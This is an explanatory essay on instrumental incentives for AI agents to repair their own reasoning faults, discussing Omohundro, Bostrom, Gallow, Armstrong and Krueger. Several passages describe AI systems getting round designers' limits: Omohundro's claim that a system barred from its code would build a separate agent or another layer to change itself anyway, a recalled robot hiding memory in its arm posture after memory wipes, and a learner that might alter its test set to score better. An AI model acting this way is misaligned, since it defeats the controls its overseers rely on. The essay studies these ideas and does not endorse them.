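# Instrumental Incentives of AI Agents to Repair Their Own Reasoning Faults

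## Reasoning faults, goals and reasons to repair

An artificial agent is a computer system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. It may hold a false belief, follow a poor rule for turning beliefs into choices, or miscalculate, and each of these faults makes it achieve less of its goal. Since better reasoning usually achieves more, an agent with almost any goal seems to have a reason to find and fix its own faults. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the best-known early statement of this idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves.

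If AI agents have an incentive to repair their own reasoning faults, designers may expect a capable system to correct the mistakes they left in it. But designers who hope to keep a system safe by limiting how well it reasons have to worry that the limits will not last.

### Agents, goals and reasons

This section's argument applies to agents however engineers build them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture on the same paper, describes an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it, whether it consists of neural networks, theorem provers or something else. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) gives a more exact model, in which an agent has a policy, a function from everything it has done and perceived so far to its next action. The policy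 depends on a belief, which gives a probability to each thing the agent might perceive next; a utility function, which measures how good each course of events is; and a discount factor, which sets how much less a benefit counts for each step of delay.

A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives deliberately odd examples, such as an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate the decimals of pi without end. "Wants" here means only that the system selects actions by how well they serve the goal, and implies no feeling or urge. Bostrom makes the same point about Omohundro's word "drive". Most people fill in a tax return because doing so averts trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

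The tax return also illustrates an instrumental reason, which is a reason to do something because it serves a final goal. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Way gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking and so has a reason to stop buying cigarettes. Philosophers describe reasons as passing from ends to means, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) lists several cases in which a reason for the end provides little or no reason for the means. The means may cost too much. Someone who ought to take a job in Alaska should not fly there if the ticket costs more than the job will pay. The means may be unlikely to work, as when a professor who never finishes his book reviews considers accepting another one. Or the means may be superfluous, because the end will come about anyway. Likewise, a repair can use more resources than it saves, it can fail,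 or it can be pointless because another component already catches the error. The claim that an agent has an instrumental reason to repair a fault is therefore weaker than the claim that it ought to, and weaker still than the prediction that it will.

Suppose a woman wants a gin and tonic, but the bottle she thinks is gin contains petrol. On one theory that the encyclopedia describes, her reasons depend on her actual circumstances, so she has no reason to mix the drink, while on another they depend on her beliefs, so she has one. An agent with a fault it does not know about is like the woman who does not know about the petrol. Removing the fault would serve the agent's goal, and in that sense a reason to remove it exists, but that reason cannot influence what the agent does until the agent believes something that points to the fault.

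### Self-repair and successors

An agent self-repairs when it removes a fault from itself or from a successor it builds. A successor is the changed version of the agent, or the new agent, that results. It makes little difference whether an agent edits its own code or writes a second program to take over its work, and the forum commenter dxu, commenting on the post *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, treats the two as the same. Engineers who find a bug and retrain the system are doing ordinary repair, since the agent did not choose it.

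In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) restate this in terms that fit current software. They represent the agent as a program *p* and a proposed update as a program *q*. The update might be a code patch, a rewritten prompt, a new checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's trained parameters) or a different policy for using tools. An automated gate, such as a test suite or a second model acting as reviewer, then accepts or rejects *q*. The update is a real improvement if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*), where *J* is a score for true performance that may be impossible to compute. Moser and colleagues take *J* to measure whatever the people running the system care about. To determine what an agent has reason to do, *J* must instead measure success at the agent's own final goal, which can differ from what those people care about.

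Self-repair here means an agent changing how it believes, computes or chooses without changing its final goal, so not every self-modification is a repair. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes changes to an agent's policy from changes to its utility function, and mentions a harmless kind of policy change that speeds up computation while leaving behaviour essentially unchanged.

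### Three kinds of reasoning fault

A reasoning fault is a defect in how an agent forms beliefs, computes or chooses, not in what it wants. A defect counts as a fault if it makes the agent less successful at achieving its own final goal.

One kind of fault is a false belief that evidence cannot shift. The example that dxu gives is an agent with a built-in certainty that 51 is a prime number, although 51 is 3 × 17. Ordinary mistakes are not faults in this sense. An agent that wrongly believes a bridge to be open will change its mind when it meets the barrier, and its reasoning has then worked as it should. The certainty about 51 is different because of how an agent updates its beliefs. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing evidence *E* is

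P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) / [P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) + P(*E* | not *H*) P(not *H*)].

If the agent starts with P(*H*) = 1, then P(not *H*) = 0, so the second term in the brackets is zero and the result is 1 for any evidence that *H* does not rule out. If *H* does rule out the evidence, the formula gives no answer. If this agent has to pack 51 jars into a crate in equal rows, it will dismiss three rows of 17 as impossible.

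An agent can also have sound beliefs but a bad rule for choosing. Omohundro describes a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Each preference looks harmless by itself, but together they keep him travelling in a circle, because whichever city he is in, he prefers another. He spends time and fuel on every leg and never ends up better off by his own standards.

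The remaining kind is a computing error. For example, a delivery planner might know the right driving times and follow the sensible rule of taking the quickest route, but fail to carry digits when it adds. It adds two legs of 58 and 67 minutes and gets 115 instead of 125, so it prefers this route to a direct one of 120 minutes. This choice violates the planner's own rule, and the planner will find the discrepancy if it adds the figures again by another method. The circling traveller cannot find his fault by checking his decision against the rule that produced it, because the decision follows that rule. Tětek and colleagues put both cases in one category, agents that do not always choose the optimal action. The difference does not matter for their purposes, but it matters for self-repair because the two faults leave different evidence.

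### A goal that others dislike is not a fault

A goal that other people find pointless or repugnant is not itself a reasoning fault. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis states that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An agent that counts sand grains can excel at all three, and if it does, arguing that it could spend its time better would not reveal a fault in its reasoning.

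Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue similarly in "Orthogonality", a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a person who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. That person would not stop after noticing that cubes are boring, and neither would a machine that does whatever it calculates will produce the most cubes. The machine might predict human moral judgments very well, and score highly on an ethics exam, without those judgments motivating its actions.

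The separation between goals and reasoning faults could fail if an agent could want paperclips for their own sake only by being unable to reflect on how pointless paperclips are. The odd goal would then be a symptom of a reasoning fault, and repairing the fault would threaten the goal. According to the LessWrong page on the *orthogonality thesis*, the thesis would be false in that case. Its defenders reply that making paperclips for their own sake takes the same skills as making them for pay, so the agent doesn't need to be unable to reflect. That seems right as a claim about which agents are possible, but it doesn't settle which goals a given training method will tend to produce.

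Some cases are close to the boundary between goals and reasoning faults. Bostrom borrows one from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and notes only that the man could still plan impeccably. By the test above, his indifference to pain on Tuesdays is part of his goal, so he has no reasoning fault to repair. Omohundro describes an agent whose goal is to maximise the time during which its stored utility function has the value zero. The agent serves this goal best by overwriting that function, so it has a reason to change its goal even though its reasoning has no faults.

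What counts as a defect depends on whose standard applies. Tětek and colleagues list four kinds of imperfect agent: those that choose poorly, hold inaccurate beliefs, discount wrongly, or have a utility function that departs from human values. The last kind belongs on the list because they measure loss from the human side, but from the agent's side it is not an imperfection. This is why *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers that an AI will fix what it sees as flaws.

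### Two faults with the same expected cost

A hypothetical planning agent makes 1,000 decisions a day. Its final goal is to accumulate as many units of some benefit as it can, but it has two faults. Fault A loses 1 unit on every decision. Fault B loses 1,000,000 units on one input in a million and has no effect on the rest. Either fault could be a persistent false belief, a bad rule or a computing error.

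Over a million decisions, which take the agent 1,000 days, fault A causes a loss of 1,000,000 units. The expected loss from fault B is the same (a million decisions × a one-in-a-million chance × 1,000,000 units). If the decisions' inputs are independent, the chance that B has caused no loss after *n* decisions is (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ.

| Time in operation | Loss from fault A | Chance that fault B has never shown |
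|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000 units | 99.9% |
| 100 days | 100,000 units | 90% |
| 1,000 days | 1,000,000 units | 37% |
| 2,303 days (over six years) | 2,303,000 units | 10% |

An agent that knew about both faults and cared only about expected units would have equal reason to remove either. It loses 1 unit per decision on average to each fault, so with *n* decisions still to make, either repair is worth up to *n* units. But Fault A leaves a thousand traces in the first day's records, while Fault B will most likely leave none for more than a year and a half, and its first trace will appear only when the loss occurs.

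The one-in-a-million figure applies to ordinary use. Someone who discovers what triggers fault B can send that input on purpose, as often as the agent will accept it. An input chosen because it triggers a fault is called an adversarial input, and its past frequency is a poor guide to how often it will arrive in the future.

### Rare inputs and unconsidered inputs

Fault B depends on a rare input, meaning a situation or message that the agent meets very seldom in ordinary use. The input's rarity in the world does not determine how it figures in the agent's own model of what could happen, and there are at least three possibilities.

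The agent may have considered the input and estimated its effects correctly. It then multiplies one in a million by 1,000,000 units to get an expected loss of 1 unit per decision, which it can compare with the resources a repair would take. Or it may have considered the input and judged it harmless. For example, the trigger might be an order written in an obsolete format. The agent knows that about one in a million orders uses this format, but believes that it reads them properly. It therefore calculates an expected loss of zero, and a repair looks worthless. The mistake is in its estimate of the loss from such an order, and a single test with an old order would reveal it.

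In the third situation the agent has never considered the input. The input is missing from the agent's model of what could happen, so it has no probability at all, which is different from having a probability of zero. An agent that gives the old format a probability of zero has represented it and could in principle ask whether the zero is justified, but an agent whose model lacks the format has no entry to re-examine. Many formal models exclude this situation. Tětek and colleagues, for instance, assume that the agent's belief gives every possible perception some positive probability.

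An unconsidered input need not be rare, either. If every customer switches next week to a format that the agent has never represented, that format becomes the agent's most common input. An input is unconsidered if the agent's model leaves it out, even if the designers thought of it. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in its technical research agenda that it wanted to know how to design agents that behave as intended "even in situations never envisioned by the programmers". An agent might well have considered some of those situations itself.

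Self-repair therefore raises two questions. The first is whether an agent that reasons badly has an instrumental reason to reason better, and is the kind of system that such a reason can affect. Fault A is enough to test this. The second is whether the incentive extends to faults like B, which do just as much damage on average but give the agent almost nothing to notice, and which may depend on an input that the agent has misjudged or never considered. The answer could be yes to the first question and no to the second.

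## The view that capable agents will remove their own faults

Omohundro answers yes to both questions, as long as the agent understands how it works and the repair does not use too many resources. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that self-improvement makes systems converge on one architecture, the rational agent of economic theory. Such an agent has a utility function and a set of probabilities, keeps the two separate, takes the action with the highest expected utility and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Economists know that people often behave otherwise, but Omohundro expects the theory to describe AI systems much better, because an AI system could rewrite any part of itself that does not fit the theory.

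The argument is about systems that can examine themselves in detail. In a talk in November 2007, Omohundro described a self-improving system as one that has a model of its own program, the hardware it runs on and the logic it reasons with. Such a system can watch its own code run and reason about possible changes to it. He thought any sufficiently advanced goal-driven AI would want to become one.

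### A change that affects every later decision

Omohundro first argues that an agent that compares actions by their results will rate a good self-change very highly, because the change affects its entire future, while most actions serve a goal only once. A chess program that finds a clever move wins one game with it, but if it improves how it picks moves, it does better in every later game. If it has 10,000 games left to play, raising its chance of winning from 50% to 51% will win it about 100 more games on average.

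The effects of a bad self-modification also last. If the chess program accidentally changes its goal while tidying its code, it will play badly forever by its present standards. Omohundro therefore expects agents to deliberate before they modify themselves, study their own workings closely, and make their goals explicit. This caution matters as much to self-repair as the wish to improve does, because a system that studies itself before changing anything has a chance to notice its faults.

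He also doubted that designers could prevent any of this. If they deny the system access to its machine code, it will look for a way around the barrier. If they give it something like nausea at the thought of changing itself, it might build a separate agent to do the computations it is averse to, or add a software layer on top of its own code and make the changes there. That conclusion is too strong if the aversion is part of the agent's final goal. An agent that wants, as an end in itself, no improved version of itself to exist has no reason to build one indirectly. Omohundro allows for this in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, a September 2007 lecture, when he says that an explicit goal can override the drives, at an economic cost.

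### A preference that loses money

The next step in the argument is that faulty reasoning leaves an agent worse off even by its own standards. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis wastes time and fuel going in circles. If each move also costs $1, the loss is easy to count.

Suppose he starts in Memphis with $300. He prefers Chicago, so he pays $1 to go there. In Chicago he prefers New York, so he pays another $1, and in New York he prefers Memphis, so he pays a third. He is now back in Memphis with $297. Each move seems worthwhile to him if he values the new city at more than $1 above the one he is leaving. After 100 circuits he is in Memphis with no money. Economists and philosophers call this a money pump.

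No utility function can represent these preferences. It would have to give each city a number *u* such that

*u*(Memphis) > *u*(New York) > *u*(Chicago) > *u*(Memphis),

which would make *u*(Memphis) greater than itself. An agent that stores its preferences as one number per city therefore cannot fall into the loop. Omohundro claims that storing them this way costs little, so an agent that could choose its own design would be motivated to do it.

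Every move agrees with the traveller's preferences, but he can detect the fault in them by comparing how much money he has before and after a circuit. An agent that can read its own preferences can find the fault without travelling, by writing down the three comparisons and seeing that they form a circle. It can then delete one. If it deletes the preference for Chicago over Memphis, it stays in Memphis and keeps its $300.

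Omohundro calls a fault of this sort a vulnerability, which he defines as something that uses up an agent's resources without any benefit from the agent's own perspective. Earlier theorists of rational choice, including John von Neumann and Leonard Savage, had started from axioms that a rational agent should accept. Omohundro thought this was a weak basis for predicting an AI's behavior, since a system that had developed in some complicated way might not obey the axioms. He therefore restated the argument in terms of lost resources. A system that violates the axioms loses resources whether or not it accepts them.

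An agent's beliefs can make it vulnerable, as its preferences can. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 60% to a roulette ball landing on red and also 60% to its not landing on red. It will consider $0.60 a fair price both for a ticket that pays $1 on red and for one that pays $1 otherwise. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets takes $1.20 and pays out $1, wherever the ball lands. Omohundro calls these "Dutch bets". The expected utility theorem, as he uses it, states that an agent with none of these kinds of vulnerability must behave like the rational agent of economics. Critics dispute how much the theorem shows about real systems.

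### Competitors, evolution and self-examination

The traveller loses $1 a move on his own. A ticket seller who learns his preferences can raise the fare to just below what each move is worth to him and empty his account much sooner. Adversaries have an incentive to look for irrationalities and keep exploiting any they find, so in Omohundro's view other agents push an agent toward rationality. An agent that keeps losing money to the same trick has a strong reason to change, and if it cannot, it may go out of business. Natural selection puts similar pressure on a species when another species exploits an error in its behaviour.

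But markets and evolution push agents to fix only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. Omohundro gives the example of a bird that mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car for a rival male. It attacked the reflection for hours and came back every day for a month. If its ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, the males that ignored them would have had more offspring, and the habit would have died out. Omohundro explains much human irrationality in the same way, as behaviour in situations that seldom arose while people were evolving.

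He argues that a self-improving agent, unlike evolution, can look ahead. It examines its own structure and considers "all possible vulnerabilities", including those no competitor has discovered. If removing them does not take too many resources, it has an incentive to remove them all, and the limit of this process is a fully rational agent.

This contrast matters most for faults like B, which loses 1,000,000 units on one input in a million. At 1,000 decisions a day, half of the agents with fault B would run for about 693 days without a loss. During that time they would do as well as agents without the fault, so customers would have no reason to prefer the sound agents and natural selection would not favor them. An agent that inspected its own reasoning might find the fault on its first day. If Omohundro is right, agents have an incentive to repair even faults that ordinary competition leaves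 in place for years.

How much the contrast supports this view depends on what "all possible" includes. A bird that could read its own program would find a rule for attacking male rivals and a test for recognising them. If it realised that its reflection in still water or glass might also pass the test, it could fix the rule before it ever met a bumper, but otherwise the rule would look sound. In his November talk, Omohundro said that a fully rational system must be able to rate any situation it might get into, even a series of inputs that would make it give up one of its own concepts. It might learn, for instance, that its concept "green" should have been two, one for blue-green and one for yellow-green. He conceded that real systems are unlikely to get that far. In September he had made the more modest claim that if a system discovers a situation in which it is vulnerable, it has an incentive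 to remove the vulnerability. On that wording, the system must discover the vulnerability before it has the incentive, and the argument so far does not guarantee that it will.

### What a repair is worth

Omohundro says that an agent should weigh the cost of a change against the chances that the change will turn out good or bad. A simple formula makes this more precise. Suppose an agent has *N* decisions still to make. On each of them there is a probability *p* that the fault shows, and when it shows it costs *L* units. If the agent does nothing, it expects to lose *N* × *p* × *L*. It could instead spend *c* units on a search that finds and removes the fault with probability *d*. Its expected loss would then be (1 − *d*) × *N* × *p* × *L*, plus the *c* units it has spent. The value of the repair is the difference between the two:

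*V* = *N* × *p* × *L* × *d* − *c*

The formula assumes that the search happens before the *N* decisions and that a failed search leaves the agent no worse than before.

For fault A, which loses 1 unit on every decision, *p* and *L* are both 1. Suppose the agent has 1,000,000 decisions to make, and a search would cost 5,000 units and succeed nine times in ten. Then

*V* = 1,000,000 × 1 × 1 × 0.9 − 5,000 = 895,000 units.

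The agent should search if it will operate long enough for the repair to break even, which with these numbers takes about 5,556 decisions, or five and a half days. An agent that will stop operating in five days should leave the fault alone, so even a fault that appears in every decision is not always worth removing.

An agent that discounts the future also gains less from repairing its faults. If each decision counts for 0.999 times as much as the one before, a million decisions together count for only as much as 1,000 undiscounted ones. The benefit of repairing fault A then falls to about 900 units, which is less than the 5,000 units the search uses. Omohundro's claim that a self-change is worth so much therefore applies to agents that care about the distant future.

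All the quantities in the formula have to be the agent's own estimates, because the agent can act only on numbers it has. Suppose the agent with fault A has noticed the missing unit on each decision but thinks the loss is unavoidable. It sees no loss that a repair could prevent, so it sets *L* to zero and calculates that *V* is −5,000. It therefore does not search, even though the true value is still 895,000 units. An agent can also make the opposite mistake, wrongly suspecting a fault, and may spend 5,000 units searching for it. Omohundro's prediction that an agent will repair itself assumes that the agent's estimates are roughly right.

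Repairing a rare fault can be as valuable as repairing a common one. In the formula, fault B's tiny *p* and huge *L* multiply to 1, as do fault A's *p* and *L*. Omohundro makes a similar point about memory. A rational system would compress or discard memories unlikely to improve later decisions, but it would keep everything it had learned from one meeting with a tiger, because that knowledge might save its life.

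The condition that repairs must not take too many resources proved to be a major limitation. In later lecture slides, Omohundro wrote that full rationality requires too many resources and that real systems are irrational, though "not arbitrarily irrational". The slides give a formula for the perfectly rational action and the number of computational steps it needs, which grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks. With ten possible sensations and ten possible actions at each moment, looking ten moments ahead would take on the order of 10²¹ steps.

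He therefore proposed a more modest model, in which a rational designer considers all the programs that fit within some limit of time and memory and picks the one with the highest expected utility. He suggested that evolution shapes organisms in roughly this way, and that a self-improving system does the same with its successors. Such a successor would still have faults, but only those not worth removing. This version is easier to defend than the claim that an agent will remove every fault, but it gives designers less reason to expect any particular fault to be removed.

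In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom reaches a similar position without relying on the expected utility theorem. He lists cognitive enhancement, meaning improvement in an agent's rationality and intelligence, as a convergent instrumental goal. Such goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many different agents are likely to pursue them. For example, better planning would help the machine that counts sand grains on Boracay, and a faster algorithm would help the one that calculates pi. Bostrom thinks the incentive would be especially strong for an agent that could become the first superintelligence, since it might then be able to shape the future according to its preferences.

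Bostrom is more cautious than Omohundro about small inconsistencies. An agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses little by having incoherent beliefs, and Bostrom sees no strong general reason for it to remove them all. In terms of the formula, the agent's estimate of *p* is close to zero. Omohundro could reply that a bookmaker may turn up later and that an agent with a long future should prepare for one. Whether preparing is worthwhile depends on how likely such a meeting is and how many resources the preparation would use.

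### Faults that disappear in a successor

The formula treats repair as a search for a fault that the agent suspects. A fault might also disappear without a search, because the agent builds a successor without it. The commenter dxu argued for this in 2019, under the machine-learning researcher David Krueger's post *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*. Krueger had used the phrase for the idea that AI systems grow more rational as they grow more capable, and had said he doubted it. dxu replied that most departures from rationality are not reflectively stable, meaning that an agent that reasoned in those ways would not choose to keep doing so. Of dxu's three examples, an agent that follows causal decision theory is the hardest to assess, because people disagree about whether following that theory is a fault.

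The first example is an agent that is unshakeably certain that 51 is prime. Suppose that it is rational in every other way and can build a successor. It has no reason to make sure that the successor believes 51 is prime. Even if it wanted the successor to believe this, it would see no need to build the belief in, because it regards the primality of 51 as an ordinary fact of arithmetic that any competent reasoner can work out. So it gives the successor sound general methods of arithmetic, and the successor uses them to work out that 51 is 3 × 17 and therefore not prime.

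The original agent in this example never learns that it had a fault. It does not need to estimate *p* or *L*, or ever to have thought of the jars. This makes the example more encouraging for designers than one in which the agent must first find its mistake. But the result depends on how the agent builds its successor. The successor will not have the odd certainty if the agent writes a new reasoner from general principles, but it will if the agent copies its own code and edits a few other parts. Testing could also bring the fault back, because if the original asks the successor whether 51 is prime, the original will mistake the correct answer for a bug and may try to fix it.

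The second example is about a preference. dxu imagines an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible but assigns a utility of −10,000 to any future in which a certain 64-character string is printed on paper. The string is a hash, the output of a function that turns any text into a fixed-length code that looks random. Nobody would print it by accident, because each character can take 16 values and the chance that 64 random characters match it is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

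When this agent considers what kind of successor to build, it reasons that the string is extremely unlikely to appear by chance. The only plausible way for it to appear is that another intelligence inspects the agent's utility function, notices the strange entry and threatens to print the string unless the agent gives it something. If the successor's utility function lacks the entry, nobody can gain by making the threat, so the string will almost certainly never appear on paper. The agent's dislike of the string therefore leads it to build a successor without that dislike.

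Another commenter on *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* called this a self-defeating preference, one that is more likely to be satisfied if the agent does not have it. The dislike is part of the agent's final goal, so dropping it is not self-repair in the strict sense, and dxu also says that the dislike is not really a form of irrationality. The example does show that concern about exploitation could lead an agent to change even its goals. If the agent thought such a threat had a one in a thousand chance of being carried out, its expected loss would be 10 units, and it would give up as much as that to prevent the threat. Deleting the entry from its utility function works only if potential extortionists find out. Someone who had read the old utility function and did not know about the change might print the string anyway.

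The agents in these examples are almost perfectly rational, with one small flaw added, and dxu acknowledges that this makes them easy to analyse. Agents whose behaviour fits the theory less well, such as humans, might not correct themselves in the same way. dxu calls the examples suggestive and concludes that the tendency to self-correct exists in some types of agent and perhaps in most.

In the hash example, the agent can reason about an extremely rare input because the string is written in its utility function. It comes across the string as soon as it examines its own goals, and can then consider who might print it and why. The example is therefore weak evidence that a capable agent would deal with a fault on a rare input it has not thought of. If an obsolete order format triggers Fault B, and neither the agent's goals nor its records mention that format, the agent would have to think of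 the format before it could reason about it in this way.

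## The view that the incentive is weak or absent

Some critics of Omohundro's argument doubt that a typical AI system would have a reason to repair even fault A, which loses it a unit on every decision. Others think that a capable agent would have a stronger reason to leave itself unchanged than to make repairs.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 5*, divide Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that an AI with no special design could come to improve itself and become a utility maximiser. They accept this because each step makes the AI better at achieving its goal and so is consistent with its original program. The strong claim is that such an AI very probably would. They find this plausible but think it needs assumptions that Omohundro did not defend.

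### Four objections to becoming fully rational

Omohundro relies on the theorem that an agent can lose resources for nothing if its choices do not maximise expected utility. Armstrong and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it gives every agent sufficient reason to change.

The first argument for this view is that computation is limited. No real agent can calculate the expected utility of every possible action, as Omohundro concedes, so an agent that tries to become rational gets only part of the benefit. This is a good objection to the prediction that every fault will disappear, but a weak objection to the prediction that an agent will repair a particular fault, because correct reasoning often takes no more computation than faulty reasoning. A delivery planner that fails to carry digits when adding would use about as much computing time if it added correctly.

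An agent may also lose some of its values by becoming more rational. Armstrong and colleagues call expected utility maximisers "totalitarian" because they sacrifice anything their utility function omits for the smallest gain in what it includes. For example, a gardening robot might keep a lawn tidy and, out of habit, steer around hedgehogs. If it writes its goals down as a utility function and forgets the hedgehogs, its successor will mow through a nest to tidy another half a metre of grass. A robot that understands itself poorly cannot tell in advance what it will forget, so it might decide that becoming rational is too dangerous.

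Some repairs require an agent to change its goals, even if most do not. The robot can correct its arithmetic without changing how it treats hedgehogs. The traveller who circles between Memphis, Chicago and New York can stop by deleting any one of his three preferences, but which one he deletes determines where he settles. Wherever that is, he gives up a city he now prefers to it, and the theorem does not determine which preference he should delete.

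A further objection is that an exploitable agent may lose little in practice. People buy extended warranties and fall for marketing gimmicks, but they seldom lose money to the same blatant trick repeatedly. An AI that could limit its losses equally well would have little reason to eliminate the rest. A perfect maximiser would not accept even small avoidable losses, but an agent that is not yet a maximiser might. This objection is persuasive for faults that do harm only when someone exploits them. Fault A does harm without an exploiter, and an agent need not be a perfect maximiser to prefer having a million units to losing them. The objection is weaker still for Fault B, because anyone who learns the trigger can use it against every copy of the agent.

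Finally, the members of a group might all agree to give up some rationality for the sake of cohesion. For example, several trading agents might promise to honour their deals even when breaking one would be profitable, and agree not to look for such opportunities. Bostrom describes a related case in which an agent makes honouring its commitments a final goal so that others will trust it. One might reply that such agreements are fragile, because a member that secretly reasons better can gain at the others' expense. And if an agreement does hold and every member does better under it, keeping it serves each member's goal and is not a reasoning fault.

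Armstrong and colleagues concede that the case for becoming rational is strongest in a competitive environment, where others are likely to find and exploit an agent's weaknesses. The strength of the incentive therefore depends on an agent's surroundings as well as its design. An AI that bargains with strangers has more reason to remove its inconsistencies than one that catalogues photographs for a museum.

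### Human beings as a test case

Omohundro cites people's desire for self-improvement as evidence for his thesis. Armstrong and colleagues reply that people who lack this desire should count as evidence too. If an AI could have any motivation that a human can have, the thesis ought to apply to humans, but much human behaviour does not fit it. Financial traders may come closest to maximising expected utility, but only at work and only with money. Many people never try to reason better, and some give up mental ability for other pleasures. The Puritan minister John Cotton warned that learning and wit make a person more fit to serve Satan.

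A commenter on the post objected that people who trade rationality for pleasure are not a counterexample, because better reasoning is valuable as a means, and people give up means to get what they want for its own sake. Spending money on a trip to Tahiti, for example, does not show that the money was useless. Another reply in the comments was that people have short working lives and discount the future steeply, so years of study may not benefit them enough to be worthwhile, but few AIs would face those limits.

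These replies successfully defend the claim that better reasoning is useful for almost any goal, but they give less support to the prediction that agents will seek it. If a person's final goal can outweigh the value of clear thinking, so can a machine's, and the machine will then keep its fault.

### Worth having and worth pursuing

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* infers directly from the usefulness of being smarter that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks this kind of inference conflates the claim that an agent would benefit from having some ability with the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and might fail anyway.

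He gives the example of a superintelligent agent called Sia whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. If Sia stops to improve her cognition, you wait longer for the milk. The example is convincing for a long programme of self-improvement but less so for a quick repair. If a fault is about to send Sia to a hardware shop, she will get you the milk sooner by taking a second to correct it.

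Gallow also asks what Sia would do if her desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He represents a desire as a function that gives a number to each way the world could be, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy Sia better. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many of these functions favour each act, since reversing the sign of every number turns a function that favours one act into a function that favours the other. He finds that with random desires, Sia is no more likely than not to choose acts that enhance her cognition. He does find some tendency to choose acts that leave less to chance, keep more choices open for later, or preserve her present desires.

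This result is a reason not to derive the incentive from rationality alone, but it is less informative about the agents that engineers build. Gallow grants the random draw for the sake of argument, and allows that training an AI for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task. By definition, a reasoning fault hinders the agent's own goal, so a repair that took no resources and had no other effects would serve any agent that had the fault. The remaining doubt is whether the resources and side effects of a real repair would outweigh its benefit.

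Bostrom lists several reasons why an agent might not benefit overall from improving its reasoning. An agent with access to reliable experts may have little use for better reasoning of its own. Knowledge takes time to acquire and memory to store, and some agents may value not knowing certain things for its own sake. He mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

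### Krueger's doubts about convergent rationality

These objections all concern agents that could weigh a repair and might decide against it. In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, Krueger asks whether many AI systems are such agents. By rationality he means choosing actions for their consequences. He suspects that convergent rationality is wrong, at least in its strong form, but calls his discussion hand-wavy.

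His main example is a supervised learner, a program that learns from examples with the right answers attached. Suppose it has to label photographs as cats or dogs, and one in ten is so blurred that either answer is equally likely. Even the best possible learner will then get only 95% right, because it has to guess on the blurred ones. But if the test set contained only cats, the learner could score 100% by answering "cat" every time. A system that chose its actions to raise its score would therefore try to change the test set.

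Krueger reports that, in his experience as a machine-learning researcher, typical learners do not do this even when they have the opportunity. When a commenter asked for an example, he cited unpublished work and a similar experiment in a workshop paper. One can describe the learner as ignorant of the strategy, indifferent to it, or irrationally blind to it because of how its designers built it. A strong version of convergent rationality predicts that the blindness would disappear with enough capacity and pressure to score well.

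The blindness is probably not a reasoning fault in the sense used here. The training procedure adjusts the learner's parameters to reduce errors on the examples it receives. This does not mean that the learner has a high score as its final goal, any more than a thermometer has the goal of being accurate. If the learner has no such goal, it loses nothing it wants by ignoring the test set, so it has no incentive to change.

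Krueger also argues that rationality is more or less a design choice. Engineers can build a system that ignores everything beyond the next few steps, give it a flawed model of its environment, or restrict the hypotheses it can consider. For instance, a delivery planner that can represent only steady relationships between traffic and delay will never consider that a bridge might jam suddenly once 400 cars are on it. More data will improve its estimates but won't add that possibility.

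Krueger acknowledges that such limits can fail. He and a commenter both recalled an experiment in which a learning system without a lasting memory stored information in its surroundings or its own posture. In the commenter's version, the designers periodically wiped a simulated robot's memory, and the robot kept information in the position of its arms. If they remembered correctly, a system can get around a limit without editing its own code.

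An agent with a short horizon can also stop its goals from shifting over time without becoming less short-sighted. One commenter considered an agent that at any moment cares only about the next hour. At noon it cares about what happens before one o'clock, and at half past twelve it will care about what happens before half past one. If it builds a successor at noon, it has no reason then to want the successor to care about anything after one o'clock, so it builds one that cares only about that fixed hour. The successor's goals no longer shift, but it is as short-sighted as the original agent. Another reply pointed out that an agent that cares only about its current decision would probably build no successor at all.

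Krueger compares this with the ordinal numbers, which mathematicians use to continue counting past the finite numbers. The first ordinal after all of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on is ω. Adding one to a finite number always gives another finite number, so counting up from zero never reaches ω, but counting can continue from ω to ω + 1. In the same way, an agent might keep improving without ever crossing certain limits, because only an agent already beyond them would choose to cross them.

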